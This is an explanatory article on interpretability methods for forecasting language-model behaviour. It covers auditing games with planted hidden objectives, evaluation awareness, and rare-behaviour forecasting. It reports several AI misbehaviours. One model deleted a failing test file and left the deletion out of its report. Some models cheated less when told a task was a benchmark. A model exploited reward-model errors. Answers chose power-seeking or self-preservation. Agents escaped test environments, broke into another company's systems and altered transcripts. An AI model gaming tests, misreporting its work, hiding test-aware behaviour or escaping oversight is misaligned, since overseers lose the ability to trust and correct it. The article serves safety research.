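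Many encouraging results don't meet this standard. Wang and colleagues chose the toxic persona feature in hindsight, and other tests used narrowly fine-tuned models, which are unusually easy to interpret. A feature may also duplicate information that is obvious from the text. If a model writes that it will hide a mistake and a "concealment" feature fires, someone who has read the text learns little from the feature.

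### Predicting the effect of editing a prompt

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for odd behaviours in ordinary use instead of planting them. In one case, a user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain a script containing the function randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 responses, Gemma gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, when it is actually 2 to 11. When the parameters were called a and b instead, only 1 of 30 responses contained the mistake, so the original names seem to have caused it.

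Their pipeline, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), finds and tests such cases in four steps:

1. The model under study answers each of 4,714 prompts 30 times. Most of the prompts come from real conversations with chatbots.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the answers and flags unexpected behaviour that occurs at least 30% of the time. It also writes a yes-or-no question for recognising the behaviour, which stays the same from then on.
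3. Opus proposes causes and tests them with 10 to 15 edits to the prompt. The model answers each edited prompt 30 times, and another language model counts how often the behaviour occurs.
4. A judge scores how well the experiments support the explanation. The team keeps investigations that score at least 8 out of 10.

The explanations can still be wrong, so the forecasting test uses only the measured effects of the edits. The forecaster estimates the probability that an edit changes the behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. The team used edits that changed it by at least 50 points as "yes" cases and edits that changed it by at most 15 points as "no" cases. The "no" cases are hard because Opus had selected each of these edits as worth testing. After the team removed vague, confounded and unrepeatable cases, 1,294 questions remained for Gemma and 1,497 for Qwen3 8B.

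The main forecaster was Claude Opus 4.8. In the baseline condition it saw only the conversation and the question. In the other conditions it could also make up to five calls to one of three tools that read activations. With the SAE feature tool, the forecaster could choose up to 32 tokens per call and get the 15 most active features on each, with their Neuronpedia labels. For Gemma, the features came from Gemma Scope 2. The other two tools, activation oracles and natural language autoencoders, use language models to describe the content of activations in words.

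The table gives AUROC on the Gemma questions for three forecasters:

| Forecaster | Conversation only | With SAE features | With activation oracle | With natural language autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.812 | 0.810 | 0.808 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.809 | 0.810 | 0.812 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.746 | 0.784 | 0.654 |

No tool improved any forecaster, and two made Gemini's forecasts clearly worse. The results for Qwen were similar. When the team varied the number of calls and tokens for Opus, AUROC changed by between −0.012 and +0.004, which is indistinguishable from zero. They tried these settings on the test questions, which should have favoured the tools. They also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night trying to improve the prompts and settings for each tool, but it did not succeed.

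### Why the tools didn't help

The tools affected some of the forecasters' answers. With SAE features, Opus changed its yes-or-no answer on 13% of the questions where the edit mattered and 8% of those where it didn't. About three quarters of these changes were to "no effect", which made Opus less accurate on the first group and more accurate on the second.

The tools usually described both the part of the prompt that the edit would change and the behaviour itself, but not whether one caused the other. Karvonen and colleagues studied this in the natural language autoencoder, whose output is the easiest to read. Among 479 questions where the edit mattered, they found an explicit statement of the cause in only 3. Weaker hints appeared in 47% of the cases where the edit mattered and 30% of those where it didn't. These hints alone gave an AUROC of 0.60, compared with 0.77 for a forecaster given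 only the conversation. Combining the hints with that forecast raised its AUROC by only 0.001.

Sometimes a tool was misleading. When asked to look up a channel's goals on the streaming site Twitch, Gemma used the channel "xqc", although the user hadn't named one. It had copied the name from the default setting of a different function in the prompt. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, so the forecaster concluded that Gemma had picked a celebrity and that changing the default wouldn't matter. Without the tool, the forecaster had identified where the name came from.

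SAE features probably have the same weakness, since their labels mostly describe when a feature fires and not what it does.

### How far the result reaches

The experiment is evidence against having a forecaster read a labelled list of features for a single conversation. It doesn't cover ablation, steering, attribution graphs, or classifiers trained on the features of many prompts. The team allowed only reading because a forecaster who could change the prompt or the activations would come close to running the experiment instead of predicting its result. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the missing causal information may require access to the weights or circuits, or that it may be in the activations but current tools can't extract it.

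The behaviours were also fairly simple, and each had a cause in the prompt that someone could edit. In a comment on *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, a post about the results, co-author Samuel Marks calls this a fair test, but not one where he expected the tools to help most. He is more hopeful about cases where outputs can't settle the question. For example, a model may refrain from serious harm only because the situation looks like a test, and it's hard to build a scenario realistic enough to show this.

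Such cases are also the ones where nobody can easily check the tool. In their blog post, Karvonen and colleagues say that causal claims based on these tools should count only as suggestive evidence. They add that most case studies in *system cards*, the reports that developers publish about new models, don't compare the tool's user with someone who read only the transcript. Without that comparison, it's hard to tell how much the tool contributed.

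### Training models to predict their own changes

CHIVE's experiments were useful as training data. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models to answer a follow-up question about whether a given edit to the prompt would change the behaviour in their own responses. They trained Qwen3 8B on about 37,000 examples that Opus had investigated, and Qwen3.5 397B on about 40,000 that it had investigated itself. On new investigations, both scored within 0.03 AUROC of Opus 4.8, which read the same conversations. This was also true on simulated conversations from an automated safety-testing tool, which were unlike the training data.

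The training carried over to a different task as well. The team added hints to prompts and asked each model whether removing the hint would change its answer. In one set, users asked whether the writer of a post was in the wrong and gave their own opinion. In the other, an MMLU question came with a cue such as a professor's supposed answer. The table shows how often each forecaster said yes:

| | Opinion mattered | Opinion didn't matter | MMLU cue mattered | MMLU cue didn't matter |
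|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B before training | 100% | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen3 8B after training | 82% | 9% | 83% | 53% |
| Opus 4.8 predicting Qwen3 8B | 67% | 12% | 75% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5 397B before training | 0% | 0% | 19% | 1% |
| Qwen3.5 397B after training | 11% | 0% | 45% | 1% |
| Opus 4.8 predicting Qwen3.5 397B | 32% | 3% | 62% | 3% |

Before training, the small model almost always said yes and the large one almost always said no. After training, the small model distinguished the cases well for opinions but gave many false alarms for MMLU cues. The large model still said yes too rarely, although it separated the cases better when measured by AUROC than by its yes-or-no answers.

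This doesn't show that the models learned to inspect their own activations. To test for that, the team trained Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B on the same data about one of the two models. That model predicted its own behaviour no better than the other model predicted it. Both had probably learned how that model tends to behave, as an outside observer could. Belinda Li and colleagues had earlier found an advantage for self-prediction with the same two models, but only on prompts with hints, so the question remains open.

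The team also trained models to explain their behaviour in their own words. The explanations helped weak forecasters but misled strong ones with confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

### Finding planted objectives

Activation tools have done better in *auditing games*, in which an investigator has to discover a behaviour that researchers have trained into a model. The best-known example is a 2025 game by Samuel Marks and colleagues, in which the model had a hidden objective. According to Karvonen and colleagues, tools like the ones they tested gave investigators a clear advantage in this game and later ones.

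They think the main reason is that narrow fine-tuning makes the planted concept active where it doesn't belong. In one game, the model had to keep a word secret. Investigators could find the word by listing the concepts active just before the model's answer and picking out those that appeared nowhere in the conversation. Similar strategies work on the models with hidden objectives, but not on a case like randomNum, where the cause is an ordinary part of the prompt.

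Reading activations isn't always the best way to identify a model's behaviour, even when the behaviour was planted. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues made 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour for *AuditBench* (2026). They gave an investigating agent various tools and measured how often it identified the behaviour. The agent did best with tools that helped it question the model and didn't need access to the model's activations.

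Other evidence is more favourable. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents with these autoencoders beat baselines on an auditing benchmark and could succeed without the model's training data. Anthropic also used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release. In one case, a model answered an English prompt in Russian, and the tool pointed to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts but not the answers.

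Karvonen and colleagues checked whether such a discovery required the tool. They described the behaviour to two older Claude models and asked for possible causes. Opus 4.1 included the right cause in its first three guesses in all 10 attempts, and Opus 4.5 did so in 6 of 10. For three other published cases, the right cause was among the first three guesses in at least 8 of 10 attempts. The tool may still have helped the investigators choose between explanations, but they could probably have thought of the right one without it.

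### Whether a model behaves differently in a test

Forecasts from safety tests assume that a model will behave the same way in real use. That assumption fails if the model detects tests and behaves better in them, so developers have started to look for signs of *evaluation awareness*, which means treating a situation as a test. These signs may not appear in the model's output, which is a reason to look at its activations.

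For the Claude Mythos Preview system card (2026), Anthropic removed test conversations that openly mentioned testing or monitoring, then had a language model describe the activations just before each remaining response. Anthropic found evaluation awareness in 7.6% of the model's turns, and in most of these the model hadn't mentioned it. In coding sessions from real use inside the company, Anthropic found it in only 7 of about 2,700 turns.

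To measure its effect on behaviour, the team steered an early version of the model away from three directions, which came from pairs of similar prompts rather than from a sparse autoencoder. One direction separated prompts in which an agent recognises a test from prompts in which it doesn't. As controls, the team used directions from pairs unrelated to safety, such as a train arriving and a train leaving.

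Suppressing evaluation awareness moderately increased misaligned behaviour, mostly helping people with harmful requests. Deception rose only slightly. The steered model still misbehaved less than the previous Claude models did without steering. The experiment suggests that ordinary tests make the model look somewhat safer than it is. That is a useful forecast, but Anthropic didn't compare it with misbehaviour in real use. Steering might also have weakened the model's caution directly, though the control directions had only modest or non-significant effects.

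SAE features played a smaller part in the audit. In one case, the model had to fix failing tests without modifying the test files. When its fix broke another test, it deleted that test's file and didn't mention the deletion in its report. A feature for knowingly breaking rules was active during the deletion. The verbal descriptions of the activations also referred to a grader on about 10% of tokens, but the team found no SAE feature for this. They suspect that the dictionary was too small to have learned one. They didn't test whether thoughts about a grader affected the model's behaviour.

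Later models show more evaluation awareness. In June 2026, Anthropic described its rate in Claude Mythos 5 as significant and said that the model didn't always mention it. For Mythos 5.2, released in November, investigators with interpretability tools linked evaluation awareness to a specific choice in 43% of test conversations, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. A forecaster needs to know how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, and in which direction, more than how often investigators find it. But the new system card gives almost no estimate of either, as cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*.

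Part of a forecast can come from outputs alone. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested Claude Fable 5.2 on a task that tempts models to cheat. Adding one line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut cheating from 34% of runs to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, cheating fell only from 57% to 53%. This is a tentative result from one task, and a model told about a test may act differently from one that only suspects it. But the method measures a change in behaviour without needing to interpret any activations.

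### Forecasting rare behaviour from outputs

Outputs can also be enough to forecast behaviour that hasn't appeared in testing. A developer may test a few thousand prompts, while users send billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates the risk at this larger scale from the probability that each prompt produces the behaviour. A prompt that a model refuses nearly every time may still get a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts.

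Let Q(n) be the probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that for large n it roughly follows

−ln Q(n) = C × n^(−k)

The constants C and k are fitted to the ten riskiest prompts in the test set. Suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 has a probability Q of about 0.01%, and the riskiest in 1,000 has 0.1%. Then −ln Q falls from 9.21 to 6.91, a factor of 0.75. Multiplying by 0.75 twice more gives 5.18 and 3.89, so the forecast is about 0.6% for the riskiest prompt in 10,000 and 2% for the riskiest in 100,000.

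Many small risks can also add up. If each prompt i has a probability pᵢ, the chance that the behaviour occurs at least once is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

With 100,000 prompts that each have a probability of 1 in 100,000, this is about 63%.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, and their forecasts were within a factor of ten in 86% of cases. Across a wider range of test sizes, that figure was 72%. Their forecasts underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard distribution to all the prompts.

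They also forecast how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers under different instructions from developers. Their forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. Forecasts matter most when no instruction in the test set had made the bad answer the more likely one, and in those cases the errors were 0.14 and 0.18, respectively.

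Most of these experiments used the probability of a particular answer, which takes little compute but misses other harmful answers. In a smaller experiment, the team instead sampled 100 to 500 answers to each prompt and searched them for keywords. In three quarters of cases, they correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed 50%.

The method assumes that later prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts, so it doesn't account for attackers who adapt or for new kinds of use. It also doesn't explain what the riskiest prompts have in common. Features might help with both problems.

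### Warning signs found in hindsight

Researchers have also looked inside models during training for early signs of new behaviour. One study looked at *grokking*, in which a small network first memorises its training examples and only much later learns the general rule. Researchers worked out how the finished network does modular addition and defined a measure of how far that mechanism had developed. They then applied the measure to copies saved earlier in training and found that the mechanism had been growing long before test accuracy improved.

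The measure would have given an early warning, but the researchers could define it only because they already knew what the network would learn. In November 2026, Barez and colleagues concluded that nearly all the evidence for early warnings from inside models is retrospective in this way. They say researchers need to test such signals on outcomes nobody has yet observed before relying on them.

Their examples of forecasts made in advance mostly use behaviour. Stella Biderman and colleagues tried to predict which passages a large model would memorise, using smaller models and partly trained versions of the same model. They argue that missing a passage is the worse error, because the developer then pays to train a full model that leaks it, whereas a false alarm wastes only a cheap trial run. In another study, researchers fine-tuned small models on a task and measured how much sooner the ability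 appeared. They could then predict whether it would emerge in models trained with up to four times as much computing power.

Researchers could test internal signals in the same way. They would choose a feature and a threshold using one training run, then record a prediction for the next run and compare it with a forecast based on the model's outputs.

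## Choosing between learned features, neurons and other readings of activations

People can forecast a model's behaviour from internal signals other than dictionary features. In 2026, researchers at Goodfire argued that neurons are readable after all, and Anthropic introduced natural language autoencoders and the Jacobian lens, two new ways to turn activations into words. The choice between these options, a sparse autoencoder and a linear probe depends mostly on what someone already knows about the behaviour.

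### Whether researchers misread the neurons

Researchers turned to dictionaries because single neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts, and most of them attributed this to superposition. Cammarata, who helped produce some of the original evidence, now thinks the field misread it. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in InceptionV1 in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. They concluded that the network was storing the car feature in those neurons for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and knows of no other published circuit with the structure this explanation requires.

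InceptionV1's last layer also seemed to be evidence for superposition, because almost none of its neurons were interpretable. Cammarata attributes this to the architecture. In versions with later improvements, but the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The small ones had neurons for broad concepts, such as one for many kinds of car, while the larger ones had separate neurons for specific cars.

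This doesn't refute the results of Elhage and colleagues, whose toy networks did store unrelated features together. Those features were independent, so there was no broader concept the networks could have represented instead. The disagreement is about whether language models resemble these toy networks.

Cammarata explains most neurons that still look mixed by *recursive generalization*, in which a neuron starts with one pattern and extends to related ones during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call it polysemantic.

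In preliminary audits of Qwen3 32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron *poles* have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. These neurons can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and each end of that range is a pole. The figures depend on how many weak activations the rater includes and what counts as one job. For example, one neuron's strongest activations are about the *Titanic*, but its weaker ones include other voyages and steam engines, so a forecaster who read every activation as "Titanic" would often be wrong. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns against relying too much on any single score.

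The earlier paper *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* gives some support to both sides. It trained probes for over 100 features in seven language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. Early layers represented many features through combinations of neurons, as superposition predicts, while middle layers seemed to have dedicated neurons for more abstract features of the context. Neurons may therefore be a good unit of analysis only in some layers.

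### Predicting what a neuron will do

In November 2026, Tigges and colleagues, who include Cammarata, tested neurons more systematically in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a *mixture-of-experts* model, whose layers contain many small MLPs, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. Each neuron has two sets of input weights, g and u:

activation = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

SiLU is a smooth version of ReLU. The second factor can have either sign, which is why each neuron has two poles.

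The team first measured how many of these activations the model needs. When they ablated the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations on each forward pass, the loss rose by only 2.9%. If the original loss were 2, it would rise to about 2.06, and the model would typically give the correct token about 6% less probability.

The result means that someone explaining a single token can ignore most of the neurons. It doesn't mean that the model could do without 92% of its neurons, since different ones are weak on different tokens. If a layer uses 5,000 neurons on a token, the remaining 7.8% is still 390, whereas recent dictionaries mostly have between 10 and 150 active features. The loss is also an average, so it would barely change if the weak activations mattered only on rare prompts.

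Next, the team traced which earlier neurons make a neuron fire and which later neurons use its output. They grouped these small circuits into *modes*, each with its own function. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. A neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes. Modes depend on a neuron's connections as well as the texts on which it fires, which leaves less room to argue about what counts as one concept.

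AI agents then ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Given a description, a judge model could distinguish passages on which the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. As with feature labels, testing against random text seldom reveals that a description is too broad, and a description of a neuron that rarely fires can score high accuracy but still produce many false alarms.

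A second test is more informative because it measures the effect on the model. The team ablated a neuron, which raised the loss, and then replaced its activations with ones that the judge had predicted from the description. For strong activations, this reversed 73% of the loss increase that the method could at best reverse. For example, if ablation raised the loss by 0.010 and at most 0.008 of that were recoverable, the predicted activations would lower the loss by about 0.006. In a third test, text written from the descriptions made neurons fire more strongly than any text in a 10-billion-token collection.

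Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic. They claim that a neuron's important firings have only a few functions, which a short description can cover. These tests predict what neurons do, so they don't show whether reading neurons is better than reading features for forecasting refusals or mistakes.

Using neurons requires no extra training and leaves no reconstruction error, and the same neuron exists before and after fine-tuning, though its role may change. But neurons exist only in the MLP layers, so they can't directly show what attention moved or what the residual stream contains. A behaviour can also involve far more neurons than features, as with subject–verb agreement in Pythia 70M.

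### Describing an activation in words

A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) produces a few short paragraphs of text instead of a list of features. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build one from two copies of the model they want to study. The first copy, the *verbalizer*, receives an activation h in place of one token in a fixed prompt and writes a description z. The second, the *reconstructor*, keeps only the layers up to the one under study. It reads the description and tries to produce the original activation. Training reduces the average of

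L = ‖h − reconstruction(z)‖²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, in which descriptions that lead to smaller errors earn higher rewards.

An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never received a middle-layer activation in place of a token. The team therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read passages of text and guess what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. Training on these guesses gave an explained variance of 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

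The loss doesn't require the description to be true or even readable, so the two copies could develop a private code. To check, the team paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

Researchers can also test a description by editing it. For the couplet about the carrot, the description at the line break mentioned a rabbit. The team changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "habit" to "house", reconstructed activations from both versions, and steered Claude Opus 4.6 with the difference. About half the time, the line then ended in "mouse" or "house".

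NLAs are most useful for suggesting explanations that other methods can check. In one test, Opus 4.6 had to use a calculation tool rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. It reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool and relied on its own result. An attribution graph supported this explanation by showing that features for numbers ending in 91 were already active while the model read the question.

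Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports an auditing game in which the target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. All of them came from a hidden motive to exploit known errors in the reward models that score answers during training. An investigating agent without access to the training data found this motive in 12% to 15% of attempts with an NLA, and in less than 3% without one, even when it had other interpretability tools. Features from a sparse autoencoder revealed individual habits, such as the chocolate, but not the motive behind them.

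The agent still failed in at least 85% of attempts, and the NLA didn't help it find significantly more of the habits. The choice of layer also mattered, since reward models never appeared in the output of an NLA trained on a later layer. When the agent could search the pre-training data, which contained documents about the errors, it did well without the NLA, and adding the NLA didn't help.

### Invented details and leading questions

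NLA explanations often contain made-up claims. Given a text about Korean historical records, for example, one explanation named a source that the text never mentions. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* cites Anthropic's figures for the Opus 4.6 version, in which 64% of claims about a text's theme were plausible, compared with 28% for names and 24% for details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore give more weight to themes and to claims that recur over several tokens. They could check these rules only for claims about the text. Claims about the model's reasoning may be wrong just as often and are much harder to check.

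A low reconstruction error doesn't show that a natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes activations truthfully. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes an experiment in which an NLA for Qwen2.5 7B started from deliberately false guesses written by Claude. After training, its explained variance was 0.68, compared with 0.70 for a normal version, but 99.3% of its claims were implausible. Even in the normal version, reinforcement learning reduced the share of plausible claims from 21% to 7.6%.

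One likely reason is that most of the explained variance comes from the last part of a description, which usually quotes the token at which the text stops. An NLA trained only on these last parts reached an explained variance of 0.67. The Opus version was much more truthful than these small NLAs, so the exact rates may not apply to it. But its explained variance was lower, at 0.61, so we can't use explained variance to decide which NLA to believe.

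Compute is another limit. For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning alone took a day and a half on 16 Nvidia H100 chips. The finished NLA generates about 500 tokens for each activation, which makes it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

*Activation oracles* (Transformer Circuits Thread, December 2025) answer specific questions about an activation, such as which language the text is in. Researchers train them on questions with known answers, which an NLA doesn't need. An oracle is convenient for someone who knows what to ask, but it can use the question to guess the answer. In tests by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, simple rewording changed oracles' scores by about 10%. One oracle, given a response to a question about bypassing electronic locks, invented a reason involving memorable brand names. If an NLA's output describes the user as Russian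 without prompting, that is stronger evidence than an oracle's "yes" when asked whether the user is Russian. Neither method improved forecasts in CHIVE.

### The Jacobian lens

The *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens, is much cheaper and turns an activation into a ranked list of words. It improves on the *logit lens*, which multiplies a middle-layer activation by the model's final matrix as if no layers came in between. The logit lens gives poor results in earlier layers, because the model represents information differently there. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this with a matrix J for each layer:

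J = average of ∂h(final layer, this or a later token) / ∂h(this layer, this token)

word scores = softmax(W · norm(J h))

Each entry in J is a slope, the rate at which one number in the final vector changes when one number in the earlier vector increases slightly. On a single prompt, these slopes depend partly on how the model uses the earlier vector's information for that prompt. Averaging them over 1,000 prompts leaves what the activation generally makes the model more likely to say, immediately or later.

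The list often contains words that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the list included "halfway" and "done". When Claude reads code with a bug that nobody has pointed out, the list contains "ERROR", according to Anthropic.

Researchers can test such a reading by swapping the parts of an activation that belong to two words and leaving the rest unchanged. For example, a model asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne may use "France" as a step towards "Paris" without ever writing it. In the middle layers, swapping an unwritten step for another word was significantly more effective at changing the final answer than swapping the answer itself. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, written at Anthropic's invitation, finds this persuasive because the result would be hard to explain if "France" were only a by-product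 of "Paris". In the reviewer's own replication on Qwen3.6 27B, though, the two swaps worked about equally well on some prompts.

The lens misses some concepts because it can only list single tokens. "Prompt injection" appears as two separate words, and a list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how they relate. In roughly the first third of a model's layers, the lists are mostly unreadable. Some of the noise comes from token positions with unreliable slopes. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (*Circuits Updates*, October 2026) reduced this noise by grouping similar activations, computing a separate matrix for each group, and giving little or no weight to groups with poor readings.

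*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that the J-lens did worse at recovering GPT-2's next-token prediction at all 11 layers tested. This is weak evidence against the method, because its matrix also averages over later tokens and its purpose is to find words the model may never output. The test does show that the J-lens is a poor choice for reading the immediate prediction.

According to the review, the lens is clearly useful for suggesting hypotheses but less so for confirming them. A test reported by a reader in the comments is consistent with this. The reader tried to detect when a small Qwen model had silently followed a hint. The lens scored 0.746 on new data, compared with 0.690 for a TF-IDF classifier. This gap was smaller than the margin the reader had set in advance, so the test did not establish that the lens works better than reading the text.

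The main attraction of the J-Lens is that it needs little data and compute. The reviewer's team used 25 prompts to compute the matrices, and in Anthropic's tests 10 worked almost as well as 1,000. For a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters, four prompts took about an hour on eight Nvidia H200 chips. *Anthropic's J-Lens a research engineer's analysis* found that monitoring a model with the lens while it writes adds almost no overhead if the list of words is short.

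### Matching the method to the job

The table compares the five main options:

| | Labelled examples needed | Training cost | What it reads | Causal tests | Known failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | None for training | High, unless an open dictionary exists | A few active features per token | Ablation, steering, attribution graphs | Missing or absorbed concepts, reconstruction error, misleading labels |
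| Neurons | None | None, apart from writing descriptions | Strong activations in MLP layers | Ablation, circuits through the model's own weights | Some neurons with several roles, vague weak activations |
| Linear probe | Yes, for every concept | Very low | One concept chosen in advance | Steering along the probe's direction, often with little effect | Relies on misleading cues, can detect information the model doesn't use |
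| Natural language autoencoder | None, but it starts from another model's guesses | Very high, and slow to run | A description of one activation | Steering with an edited description | Invented details |
| Jacobian lens | None | Low | Words the model is disposed to say | Exchanging or ablating words | Concepts without a single-token name, early layers |

A linear probe is the natural starting point when someone can already name the behaviour and has labelled outcomes, since probes beat learned features in most comparisons so far, including Google DeepMind's. To investigate a single unexpected answer, one can start with the Jacobian lens, which takes little compute, and then use an NLA to describe the few tokens that seem important. Anything these methods suggest needs a separate test, such as editing the prompt or ablating a direction.

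A sparse autoencoder makes more sense for searching thousands of prompts or a whole training set for unknown patterns. It uses the same features on every text, so a program can count them, while an NLA's descriptions vary in wording and take too much compute at that scale. Neurons and transcoders are better for working out how a model computed an answer, because they connect to each other through weights that researchers can inspect.

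### How laboratories have changed course

The largest interpretability teams have become less committed to explaining everything inside a model. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that bear directly on making advanced AI safe. The team now measures progress on proxy tasks, measurable stand-ins for those problems, and encourages other researchers to do the same. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, quotes one of the team's reasons, that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours". These behaviours involve large models that work as agents in complicated environments and reason at length, whereas most of the methods above explain one token or one short prompt at a time.

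Anthropic followed a year later. On December 3, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had mainly focused on breaking models down into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Over the past year, it had moved towards work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards describing models at other levels of abstraction. One aim is to anticipate how training will change a model's behaviour.

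A major reason is that models' written reasoning is becoming less informative. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic also has more incidents to investigate, and investigators often need to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

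In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI escaped their test environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Henry, outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had written. METR found that agents had altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, and could not rule out that it had missed better attempts. Its 91-page report never mentions activations, and the investigators could not run the main model involved.

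There is still a case for full decompositions, because the readings that take less work cover only part of what a model does. Gurnee and colleagues found that automatic, well-practised computations don't use the representations that the Jacobian lens reads, and warned that a harmful behaviour might also become automatic if training reinforced it enough. NLAs describe what an activation contains, but not the algorithm that produced it. They might also miss a *backdoor*, a behaviour that only a hidden trigger sets off. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that a model may be unable to describe the trigger even when mechanistic methods can detect it.

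These gaps matter most for forecasts that a model will *not* do something, because a reading that skips part of the computation can't support such a forecast very well. Today's dictionaries also skip parts, through reconstruction error and absorbed features. If Cammarata is right about neurons, they already form a complete list of the MLP layers' parts, and AI agents could do much of the work of describing them, but attention would still need its own explanation.
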